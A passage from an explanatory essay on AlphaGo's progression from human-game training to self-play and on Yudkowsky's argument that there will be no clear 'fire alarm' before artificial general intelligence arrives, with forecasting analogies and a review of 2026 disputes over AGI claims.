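The critics look at the years before the run. Go programs had been getting better for a long time, and DeepMind (2017) gives approximate ratings for several of them:

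| Program | Elo rating | How it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | An earlier program, not based on AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,100 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,700 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,800 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Over 5,000 | Self-play only |

The public saw Go programs that started from human games become superhuman over about two years. AlphaGo Master is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that imitating humans would only get in the way. It used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60 to 0. However, when Silver and colleagues trained a network purely to imitate human players, it played better than the self-taught program at first but was overtaken within a day.

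The critic also estimated, judging by Go, that going from a skilled player to one far above any human might take 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AGI the critic expected slower returns, with each tenfold increase in computing raising a system's ability by 1.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities are spread. The same improvement, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take around 40,000 times as much computing, which companies would reach in about nine years if they managed a tenfold increase every two years.

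Go is also convenient to learn because the rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play a whole game against itself in minutes. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but a machine learning bookkeeping couldn't work through millions of financial years that quickly. Byrnes would say that people don't need millions of examples and neither would a machine that learned as they do. If so, AlphaGo Zero isn't a good guide to how fast such a machine would learn.

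The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go bears on whether anyone would notice AGI in time. Among the first things human beginners learn are "ladders", sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. The paper reports that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. A teacher who judged its level by ladders would have thought it a beginner when it was already playing well.

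### Smoke without an alarm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced Yudkowsky's essay on warning signs, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, two days before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. The essay argued that people would not agree that AGI was near until it existed.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. He attributes this to people not wanting to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so it becomes acceptable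 to leave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that there would be signs of AGI approaching but no clear warning. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one in 1942. People could also take each success in AI to mean either that machines had become more intelligent or that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. Many people drew the second conclusion about chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

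A reader of the essay added a neat illustration. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. At the start you expect to need twenty rolls, and just before the roll that ends the game you still expect to need twenty more. If insights arrive like that, an honest forecaster's estimate won't shrink as the event gets closer. (Under Lindy's Law it actually gets longer with every year that passes.)

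The events of 2026 mostly support Yudkowsky's view that progress in AI won't produce agreement that AGI is near. He imagined that sceptics would still be pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, so the signs of progress are stronger than he imagined, but people still disagree. When Brockman and Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus, Walsh and Johnson rejected the claim, and ARC Prize declined to claim that results on its own test showed AGI. Since people can't agree on whether AGI has already arrived, they are unlikely to agree that it is five years away.

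His explanation has held up less well than his prediction. He thought embarrassment kept people quiet, and in 2017 it probably did. By 2025, AAAI described some speculation about advanced AI as "no longer being futuristic" and wrote that a good number of leading academics were discussing the subject despite their field's habit of avoiding it. The heads of large companies now talk about AGI in public without apparent embarrassment. The remaining disagreement is mainly about definitions and evidence, which an alarm that made it acceptable to speak wouldn't settle.

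Yudkowsky also gave substantial weight to the possibility that outsiders would see little sign of AGI until it was finished, just as most of the world learned about the atomic bomb from the news of Hiroshima. Byrnes's scenario would naturally lead to this, because language models would go on improving in public while the research that led to AGI would look like one more set of experiments on small models.
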